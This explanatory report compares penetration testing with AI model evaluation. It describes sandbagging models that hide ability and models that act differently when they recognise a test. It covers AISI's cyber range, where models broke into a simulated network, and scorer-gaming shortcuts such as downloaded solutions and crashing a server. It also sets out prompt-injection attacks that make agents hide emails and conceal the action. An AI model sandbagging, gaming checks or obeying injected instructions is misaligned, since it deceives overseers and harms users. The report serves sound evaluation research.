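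Evaluators can look for hidden ability by filling the prompt with correctly answered examples, or by writing the opening words of the model's reply so that the reply already points to the right answer. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both as baselines, along with a method that adds random noise to all the model's internal numbers. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't hiding ability. If the score rises, the noise may have disrupted the model's tendency to underperform before it damaged the underlying ability.

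*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested how well such methods work against someone trying to defeat them. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models and could not do so reliably. Some of the models imitated a weaker model too well to be exposed by tests of their answers alone. Prompting was also unreliable, but fine-tuning on only a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance.

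That result is encouraging for evaluators who can fine-tune, but fine-tuning works better for measuring ability than for catching a sandbagger. Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Researchers had also taught the sandbaggers to underperform, and a model that developed the habit by itself might respond differently to training.

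Evaluation awareness causes a related problem. A model that recognises a test may do worse on it, behave better than usual, or, as in the summer's incidents, attack more freely because it thinks the targets are fake. Tests of ability may therefore produce scores that are too low, and tests of conduct may miss bad behaviour that appears only when the model thinks nobody is watching. Removing obvious clues from the prompt helps, but an attentive model may still notice that a simulated company has no staff or email.

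Penetration testers rarely face this problem, because a target such as a database server doesn't respond differently when it is being tested. Staff may act differently if they know about a red-team exercise, which is one reason not to tell them. The closest technical parallel is in malware analysis. Some malware checks whether it is running in an analyst's sandbox and stays inactive if it is, so analysts try to make the sandbox look like an ordinary computer. They have not solved this problem after decades of work, even though malware is far simpler than a frontier model.

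### AISI's hardest range

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on a range called Zero Energy describes a test that involved both elicitation and flaw-finding. The evaluators supplied the goal, the tools and the time, and the models looked for flaws, as Weissman's testers used to do.

#### The network

The Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier AISI ranges contained a deliberate weak route, but AISI built this one to test whether models could find and exploit a route that nobody had planted, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

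The network had three separately managed parts, for the company's general business, its administration and its research. Its defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

Each model started on a computer stocked with attack tools. It could reach the network but had no internet access and no account on the company's systems. AISI told it to recover the stored, scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave no hints about how to do this.

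#### The results

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which headlines favoured and which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI had the pre-release version of this model for testing from 10 to 13 November. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

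AISI's description of the successful runs closely matches the flaw hypothesis method. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. They built or repaired their own tools and drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models do this kind of original research in its earlier ranges, but those ranges required less of it because each contained a planted route.

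The token budget also mattered here. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million limit AISI used to estimate the doubling time. Under that limit, most of these runs would presumably have failed, and AISI would have learned little about the model's full ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

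#### The setup error

AISI intended the models to start outside the company and break into its outward-facing machines first. But a misconfigured router let models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services directly. The models still had no passwords, but AISI treats the result as one of "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold in the network. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

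This weakens the claim that the models can break into a hardened network from outside. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they can attack real companies, because real companies misconfigure routers too. Specialists spent five months securing this network and still made a mistake that exposed its internal services.

Other conditions also affected the difficulty, and a pentest client would read several of them differently from an evaluator.

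| Condition | Effect on the models' task | What it would mean in a pentest |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured router | Easier | A serious finding, probably near the top of the repair list |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation | Probably easier | A finding: switch it on and test again |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Possibly easier | A finding about how quickly the client installs updates |
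| No security staff watching or responding | Easier | A gap in the test, if the client employs such staff |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Mixed: fewer ways in, but less to search | A limit on scope |
| No internet access | Harder | Unusual, since testers normally look things up |
| The models' safeguards off | Easier | No equivalent |

#### What a client would conclude

If Zero Energy belonged to a real company and a pentest firm had delivered these results, the company would conclude that its network had at least one usable route to the research section, and would want to know exactly what it was. It would repair the router, switch on the password protection and order a retest. One successful run would be enough to justify all this. The other eleven matter to AISI because it is evaluating the attacker and wants to estimate how reliably the model succeeds.

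The client could not conclude that its security staff would have missed the attack. Fifteen hours is a long time to experiment on a monitored network, and the models had no reason to hide their activity. For the same reason, AISI's result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or cause damage once inside. The client also couldn't conclude that the repaired network was safe, because the models might have found another route without the router error. AISI would have to run the test again to find out.

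A hospital that reads the report learns that one kind of attacker has become cheaper and more capable, though the hospital's own network was not tested. If its security plan assumed that only a few skilled groups could combine original research with a long attack, it should change the plan. The National Cyber Security Centre similarly urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The report does not show that any OpenAI customer can now break into the hospital's network for $168, because AISI tested the models without the safeguards that customers face.

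Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models, mainly under the second criterion. The router error and the missing protections made the target less hardened than AISI intended, but the models' original research fits that criterion well.

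The finding also differs from that of an earlier outside test by Irregular, which found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, because the tests used different targets and evaluators can mean different things by "hardened". But anyone who had taken the earlier failure as the limit of the model's ability would have been badly wrong about Zero Energy. AISI calls its own result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve on it.

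### Measuring what a model adds

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That requires an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, give both the same task and amount of time, and usually let both use the internet. The uplift is the difference in success between the groups.

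A penetration testing client wants to know whether a competent attacker can get in. How much the tester's software contributed makes no difference to the client, so clients don't hire a second team to work without it for comparison. A model developer needs that comparison because it is deciding whether to release the tool itself. If a criminal could do equally well with a search engine, withholding the model would prevent little harm.

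Part B of the Heron 3 test uses human testers but is not an uplift trial, because nobody attempts the same attack without Heron 3. If one of the six testers succeeds, Larkfield will know that its safeguards failed, but it won't know how far the tester would have got with ordinary web pages alone.

#### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one of the most careful trials so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure of success afterwards, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

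The main measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2% in the group with AI and 6.6% in the group without it. That is about four or five people in each group, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from AI reducing beginners' chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

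The result is a useful check on test scores. Models of that period already did very well on written biology questions, but knowing the answers evidently didn't give beginners the manual skill or judgement to do the work. However, so few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could have missed a real benefit. It also covered only beginners. A trained biologist might gain more from help with one difficult step, or might need no help at all.

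Elicitation matters in this trial too, because each participant had to get useful help out of the models. A beginner who asks vague questions or gives up after a bad answer will see less of what a model can do than an evaluator would. The trial is therefore realistic for beginners who use AI in the same way, but it may understate how much the models can help people who have learned to use them well.

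Trials like this are slow. The participants worked in the summer of 2025 and the results appeared in 2026, after developers had replaced the models. AISI's range test took four days with the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so its result was available within weeks of the model's launch. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial of every model would almost always base its decisions on evidence about an older one.

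Such trials may also be less necessary for hacking than for biology, because the model can carry out the whole hacking task itself. AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra only an objective, which a beginner could have typed. If a beginner had a copy of the model without safeguards and a working harness, the model would provide nearly the entire attack on a network like Zero Energy. The uplift for an expert is harder to estimate, since an expert might have got in without the model and gained only time.

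## What a successful attack or a failed attempt proves

A penetration tester who types a database command into the sales application's search box and gets back a list of customers has proved that the flaw exists. The client can type the same command and get the same list. Some exploits are less reliable, such as those that depend on two operations happening in the right order, and may work only once in fifty tries. The client still has a defect to repair, and rarely needs to know the exact success rate first.

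A harmful answer from a model proves less, because the model can give that answer once and refuse the same prompt next time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

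Developers already assume that some wording will get past a model's refusals, so one more example tells them little. They need to know how often refusals fail, because so many people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens a thousand times a day. For a few harms, even one failure is too many. Anyone can copy working instructions for a weapon, so the first leak may cause most of the harm.

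### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose an attack has probability p of working on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that chance is about 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. A jailbreak that fails 99 times in 100 is therefore useful to someone who can resend a prompt freely. An attack with the same success rate is much less useful against a hospital's live network, where any failed attempt might alert the staff.

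If a model gives no harmful answers in n tries, its true failure rate may be zero or just low. The 95% upper bound on that rate is the value of p at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". After a thousand clean tries, the bound is 0.3%, or about 3,000 harmful answers in a million similar uses.

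| Tries with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 gets this clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | Less than 0.01% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test sets. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. These sizes are adequate for detecting harms that occur about once in a hundred tries. A clean result on AdvBench is almost no evidence against a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tries, because a model with that failure rate would still get a clean result 95% of the time.

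The same caution applies to perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in 12 of 12 runs, and solving p^12 = 0.05 gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 78% on its true success rate under those conditions. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because the network would be unsafe even at a 78% success rate.

In the invented Heron 3 test, Larkfield treats the model as capable of locking the hospital's files if it succeeds in at least two of 20 runs. If the model's true success rate were 5% per run, it would reach that threshold only about 26% of the time. Larkfield would therefore usually classify the model as incapable, though criminals who could run it 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A threshold of one success would be safer but would produce more false alarms from faulty scoring.

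A single failure can even be reassuring. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time with one that does so half as often. On 520 prompts, the worse model would fail about five times on average and the better one between two and three times. By Kaur's formula, exactly one failure is about seven times as likely with the better model, and no failures about 14 times as likely. If both rates are ten times lower, no failures favours the better model by only 1.3 to 1, and one failure favours the worse model by 1.5 to 1. A pentester would rightly report the failure in either case, but an evaluator estimating a rate has to consider how many failures to expect at each possible rate.

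### When tries are not independent

These formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Real tests often break both assumptions.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The reported rates are probably lower because 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. If 63% of the cases had a 7.5% chance per attempt and the rest never gave way, the results would be about 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what the tests found. An attacker then couldn't tell from the average whether they faced an easy case, where they would almost certainly succeed within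 a hundred attempts, or a hard one, where they never would.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* found a similar pattern in January 2025. The average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, all five tasks would have succeeded within a few tries. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately, which also avoids giving a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

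Prompts can overlap too, because test designers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper bound after a clean result then rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

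Published figures don't always allow this correction. In its model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can estimate how many prompts were dangerous but can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

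The target may also change during the test. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent a secret and an email address and invited strangers to make it reveal the secret. According to Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all failed. The rule of three would put the success rate below 1 in 2,000. But in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval reports that after about 500 emails the agent noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. It began skipping emails as obvious attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An agent that receives one malicious email among ordinary ones might be less suspicious. Most senders also made a single attempt, so the test is weak evidence about how the agent would handle a patient attacker who builds trust over twenty messages.

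#### Attackers who learn from failure

A competent attacker uses each refusal to choose the next prompt, but the prompts in a fixed test set don't depend on earlier responses. The success rate on a fixed set can therefore be far below the rate an attacker would achieve. CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new attacks against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the tasks in a public test, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack had worked 11% of the time, and the best new one worked 81% of the time. The new attack also did well in three simulated workplaces it wasn't designed for.

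The difference persists in newer models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried automated jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful purposes and found that fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Attacks that revised themselves after each response accounted for most of the remaining successes.

An expert's failure to break a model can also be strong evidence of safety. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred prompts as one try, because each prompt depends on the last. Suppose a team beats 90% of models that have a certain weakness and 10% of those that don't. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model has the weakness fall ninefold. Kaur estimates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails on 1 in 2,000 prompts rather than 1 in 1,000.

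But if the same team also beat 85% of sound models, its failure would cut the odds of a weakness by only a third. A high success rate therefore doesn't make a team's failures informative. Evaluators can estimate how often the team finds a real weakness by giving it a model known to have one, much as pentesters try their scanners on deliberately faulty applications. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well the testers did on them.

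### Lower and upper bounds on ability

If a model breaks into a test network, it is capable of at least that, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one evaluation. When other researchers gave it a better harness, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

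The rule of three doesn't remove this problem. A thousand failures with the original harness would have put a tight upper bound on the success rate with that harness, but none on the rate with the new one. A report that gives that bound as the model's maximum ability is wrong however many runs the evaluators did.

A failed attempt can still inform a release decision. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it can count as evidence about misuse if the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting results out of the model, though they doubt that evaluators in 2024 met this condition. In the Heron 3 test, the evaluators have a model without refusals and more skill than the three criminals, so failure in all 20 runs would be fair evidence that those criminals would fail too. It would be poor evidence about what the model could do alone, because the model might use abilities that nobody had drawn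 out.

Evaluators have to check successes too. CAISI searched its records of hacking tests and found that GPT-5 had solved some capture-the-flag tasks by downloading other people's solutions from the internet. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the automatic scorer marked the task as solved.

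A pentester could report either kind of shortcut as a finding. If a password is in a forgotten configuration file, the client wants to know, and the tester doesn't have to break in by a harder route. CAISI also found a task's answer in a configuration file that its agents could read, but this was a fault in the test. The result showed that the agents could find a file, but not whether they could do the hacking the task was meant to measure.

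### From the test set to untried tasks

If evaluators choose hacking questions at random from a larger collection and a model answers 60% of them correctly, it should score about 60% on the rest. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks don't come from such a collection. Evaluators have to argue separately that their questions resemble the work an attacker would do.

Kaur sets three conditions for applying a test result to ordinary use: enough tries, test prompts that represent that use, and success that doesn't depend on the test's particular wording. Adding more prompts helps only with the first condition. A model whose refusals depend on a style of wording can refuse every request in a test set, then comply when somebody puts the same request in the past tense or in another language.

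#### Unrepresentative tasks

One test result for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't carry over to another setting. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. The rule of three would put its success rate there at 1.5% or less. On a system where the model operated a graphical interface, the same attack worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The calculation was correct for the coding environment but didn't apply to the graphical interface.

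Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test set with 9,089 real user queries to see how closely the sets resemble ordinary use. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the test prompts are meant to imitate attackers, and most users aren't attackers. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test sets with, and considers building one more important than enlarging the existing sets.

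#### Leaked answers

A model can get a test's answers in two ways. If its developer trains it on text that includes the test, it may remember the solutions. If evaluators give it internet access or leave old files in the sandbox, it can look up the answers during the test, even if the test is newer than the model. Either way, the score is weaker evidence of how the model would do on tasks whose answers nobody has published. Evaluators can keep a private set of tasks and read the records of successful runs, though CAISI warns that its automated search may have missed some cases.

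#### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark, or standard test set, is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. It can still show that a new model is no worse than an old one, but it can't show how much better the new one is or where its ability ends. In July 2026 Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that the security company Armadin had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Its co-founder, David Slater, called the benchmarks "totally saturated", but also thought they tested only the most basic skills and came nowhere near measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it benefits from this view, but his two claims are compatible, because a perfect score on easy tasks shows only that a model has at least the skills those tasks require.

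### Coverage without a list

Pentesters generalise too, since they never try every possible input, but they can measure part of what they left out. If the sales application has 200 input fields and the tester has time for 150, the tester can list the other 50 in the report. The tester may still have missed a flaw in one of the 150, but the client knows which fields nobody tested. Evaluators have no such inventory, so they can only record which harms, languages and styles of attack they tried.

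Statistics can partly replace the missing list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a kind of failure the testers haven't yet seen. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge what share of animals belong to species they haven't recorded. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If testers watch 1,000 sessions with a coding agent and see 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 1.2%.

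Developers want to check this figure during testing and stop when it is low enough. But someone who checks an ordinary 95% bound every day and stops on the first day it is low enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid however often the developer checks it.

They also contrast their aim with that of software testing, which usually tries to cover a program's possible inputs evenly. For an AI system, they want to cover the ways people will actually use it, so a failure that ordinary users almost never trigger counts for little. This makes sense for accidents such as deleted files, but much less sense for misuse, because attackers look for the inputs that ordinary users never type.

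Jones and colleagues study those rare inputs. They run each test prompt many times, or directly calculate its probability of producing a harmful answer, and find that many prompts that seem to fail still have a small chance of working. They then fit a line through the ten most dangerous prompts and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The method requires the later prompts to resemble the test prompts, so it can't estimate the risk from an attacker who invents a new approach.

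### The agent-hijacking competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed gave people a reason to invent new attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with the British and American government institutes and several leading developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports over 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants, and at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models.

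Participants could insert text at one point in the material an agent read, such as a marketing email in a user's inbox. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

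A pentest report would record the same finding for all 13 models, even though their attack success rates differed. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. They succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 main scenarios, and against Opus in 13. Successes against each model kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants had evidently not run out of ways to attack any of them.

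These percentages don't measure the chance that a real attack will succeed. Unlike most real attackers, participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, but they had only one message to cause it. They also chose their own targets and could submit slight variations of an attack that had already worked. A few skilled people strongly influenced the totals. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the percentages, since roughly equal numbers of people attacked most of the models. The models date from 2025, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer ones, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

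### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One participant's template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

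This is unfamiliar to a tester who is used to flaws in a single product. The command that empties the sales application's database will probably do nothing to another company's application, because different programmers wrote its search box. The main exception is a flaw in a shared component. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, exposed thousands of unrelated products at once. Their owners could search for Log4j and list the systems that contained it, but nobody can identify the component that these 13 models share. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, which would fit the pattern, but they haven't located it.

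Attacks taken from weak models are a poor test of a strong one. Opus 4.5 would have resisted all the attacks taken from Qwen, although participants had beaten it in 13 scenarios. Attacks that beat the strongest models are much more useful to testers, who can expect them to work on competitors' models as well.

Real attackers face the same asymmetry. Somebody who wants to break into a company can buy the same firewall and practise on it in private. Somebody who wants to attack a model can practise on an openly available one, where no developer can close the account, but attacks developed on weak open models seldom worked on the strongest commercial ones. Dziemian and colleagues relied on this limited transfer when they published 95 of the successful attacks on Qwen, choosing only those that had failed against every closed model they tested.

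## Rating and reporting findings

Most people who act on a penetration test didn't watch it and have only the report. The tester writes it for a manager deciding what to pay for and a programmer who has to find the flaw. Model evaluators also write for governments and, through the system card, for the public. They are often reporting something the model can do, so they can't tell anyone which line of code to change.

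### Writing up a flaw

After the summary for managers, a pentest report describes the method by listing which pages, accounts and machines the tester tried, and when. Without this, a reader can't tell a page with no flaws from a page nobody tested. The findings come next.

The most serious finding on the sales application might be titled "Any sales login can read and change the staff records". The tester gives the address of the search page, the exact text typed into the box, and the few staff records that the rules of engagement allowed as proof. The tester then lists the steps to reproduce the finding: log in as an ordinary salesperson, open the search page, paste the text, and read the list that appears. A programmer who has never met the tester should be able to follow these steps in five minutes. The tester recommends making the application treat whatever people type as search text,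 never as a command, and removing the application's access to the staff records.

### How CVSS produces a score

The client may have forty findings to deal with, so each one needs a severity rating. Many testers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 maintained by FIRST, an association of security response teams. The tester answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Version 3.1 is the easiest to follow by hand. As the security company Sophos explains, it calculates one score for how easy the attack is and another for the damage it does.

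For the search box, four answers describe the attack. The attacker can work over the network (0.85), needs no unusual conditions (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62), and doesn't need anyone else to click on anything (0.85). Multiplying these four numbers by 8.22 gives an exploitability score of 2.835.

Three more answers describe the damage. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56). The loss of integrity is also high (0.56), because the attacker can alter records. The database keeps running, so the loss of availability is zero. The formula combines these as 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0) = 0.8064 and multiplies by 6.42, for an impact score of 5.177. The tester also answers no to an eighth question, whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. A yes would change the formula. The two scores add up to 8.012, which CVSS rounds up to 8.1 and rates "high".

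According to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, testers usually print their answers beside the score as a line of abbreviations called a vector, which shows how they reached the number. One disputed answer can change the severity rating. The score would be 9.1, or "critical", if people without an account could reach the search box, and 6.5, or "medium", if the flaw let an attacker read records but not change them.

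Critics complained that CVSS 3.1's scoring was too coarse and that it represented human safety and industrial equipment poorly. Version 4.0 added optional labels for safety and for whether an attack can be automated, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

A harder problem to fix is that people treat the base score, the number calculated above, as a measure of risk. Rapid7 (2023) says it measures severity and that few organisations spend time on the optional parts that account for real threats and their own circumstances. The same flaw in a database of canteen lunch orders could also score 8.1. The base score also rates each flaw alone, so it doesn't account for the administrator's password that the tester then found on the database server. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found that patching by CVSS severity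 alone was no better than picking flaws at random.

In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency directed federal agencies to patch software flaws according to risk (CISA, 2026). The security vendor Securin says agencies must ask whether the public can reach the machine, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them total control. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to patch the flaw and must look for signs of an earlier break-in. Other flaws can wait 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade.

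### The same report for a model

If Heron 3 locked the simulated hospital's files in three of its 20 runs, Quay Street's report would have most of the parts of a pentest report, with different contents.

| Part of the report | Sales application | Heron 3 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Overall risk is high; repair the search box first | The model crossed the agreed threshold, so release depends on the safeguard test |
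| Method | Pages, accounts and dates | Checkpoint, tools, prompts, token limit, safeguards off |
| Evidence | The typed command and the records it returned | Full records of the runs, the success rate and its uncertainty |
| Steps to reproduce | Four steps that anyone with a login can follow | The same checkpoint and software, which few outsiders can get |
| Severity | CVSS 8.1 | Above the threshold for three unskilled criminals |
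| Recommended fix | Stop treating typed text as a command | No single repair: stronger filters, restricted access or a later release |

The public rarely sees all of this in one document. The evaluators' full report usually goes to the developer, which chooses what to include in the system card. This is like a company buying a pentest and then writing the only public account of it. Reports from government institutes are a useful check, and AISI's Zero Energy report described the institute's own router error.

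Capability thresholds serve much the same purpose as severity ratings. Examples include OpenAI's "Critical" level and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", which Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes as a way to judge how far attackers could use a model for operations with severe consequences. Unlike CVSS scores, thresholds are supposed to trigger a decision when crossed. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls clear thresholds inherently difficult to set, because an ability that is advanced today may be ordinary defensive practice later.

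A threshold result also needs an explanation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends stating the harmful outcome, the attacker and their existing tools, the obstacle the model removes, and how much faster, cheaper or more reliable the attack becomes. By that standard, "three of 20 runs" is only part of a finding. Quay Street would also have to explain what the criminals could have done with the hacking tools they already had.

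### When there is no faulty part

CVSS rates flaws in systems, so it can't rate a model that acts as the attacker, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the Zero Energy test. Someone scoring its break-in could answer the CVSS questions about accounts and network access, but the answers would describe flaws in the network. The score would apply to the router or whichever service the model exploited, just as the 8.1 for the sales application applies to the search box.

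A developer can't simply delete the ability either, because the skill that helps a criminal find a flaw also helps the programmer who will repair it. The danger can change while the model stays the same, for example when hospitals patch their systems or a rival releases an equally capable model for free.

Jailbreaks are closer to ordinary flaws, since a particular safeguard has failed, but people can still disagree sharply about how serious one is. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic shut off public access. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that Anthropic called the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported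 it. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could do the same work. The two sides had no agreed scale for rating the jailbreak's severity.

After restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Graders score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
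- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily somebody could find it

Graders add up the scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the grader stops at level 0. Reviewers may raise the level that the total gives, but not lower it.

In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4j flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding what to do now, but scores go out of date, and they are hard to interpret without knowing when they were given and which tools the model was compared with. The scale also gives a secret technique a low score for ease of discovery and a public one the full score, so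 publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity.

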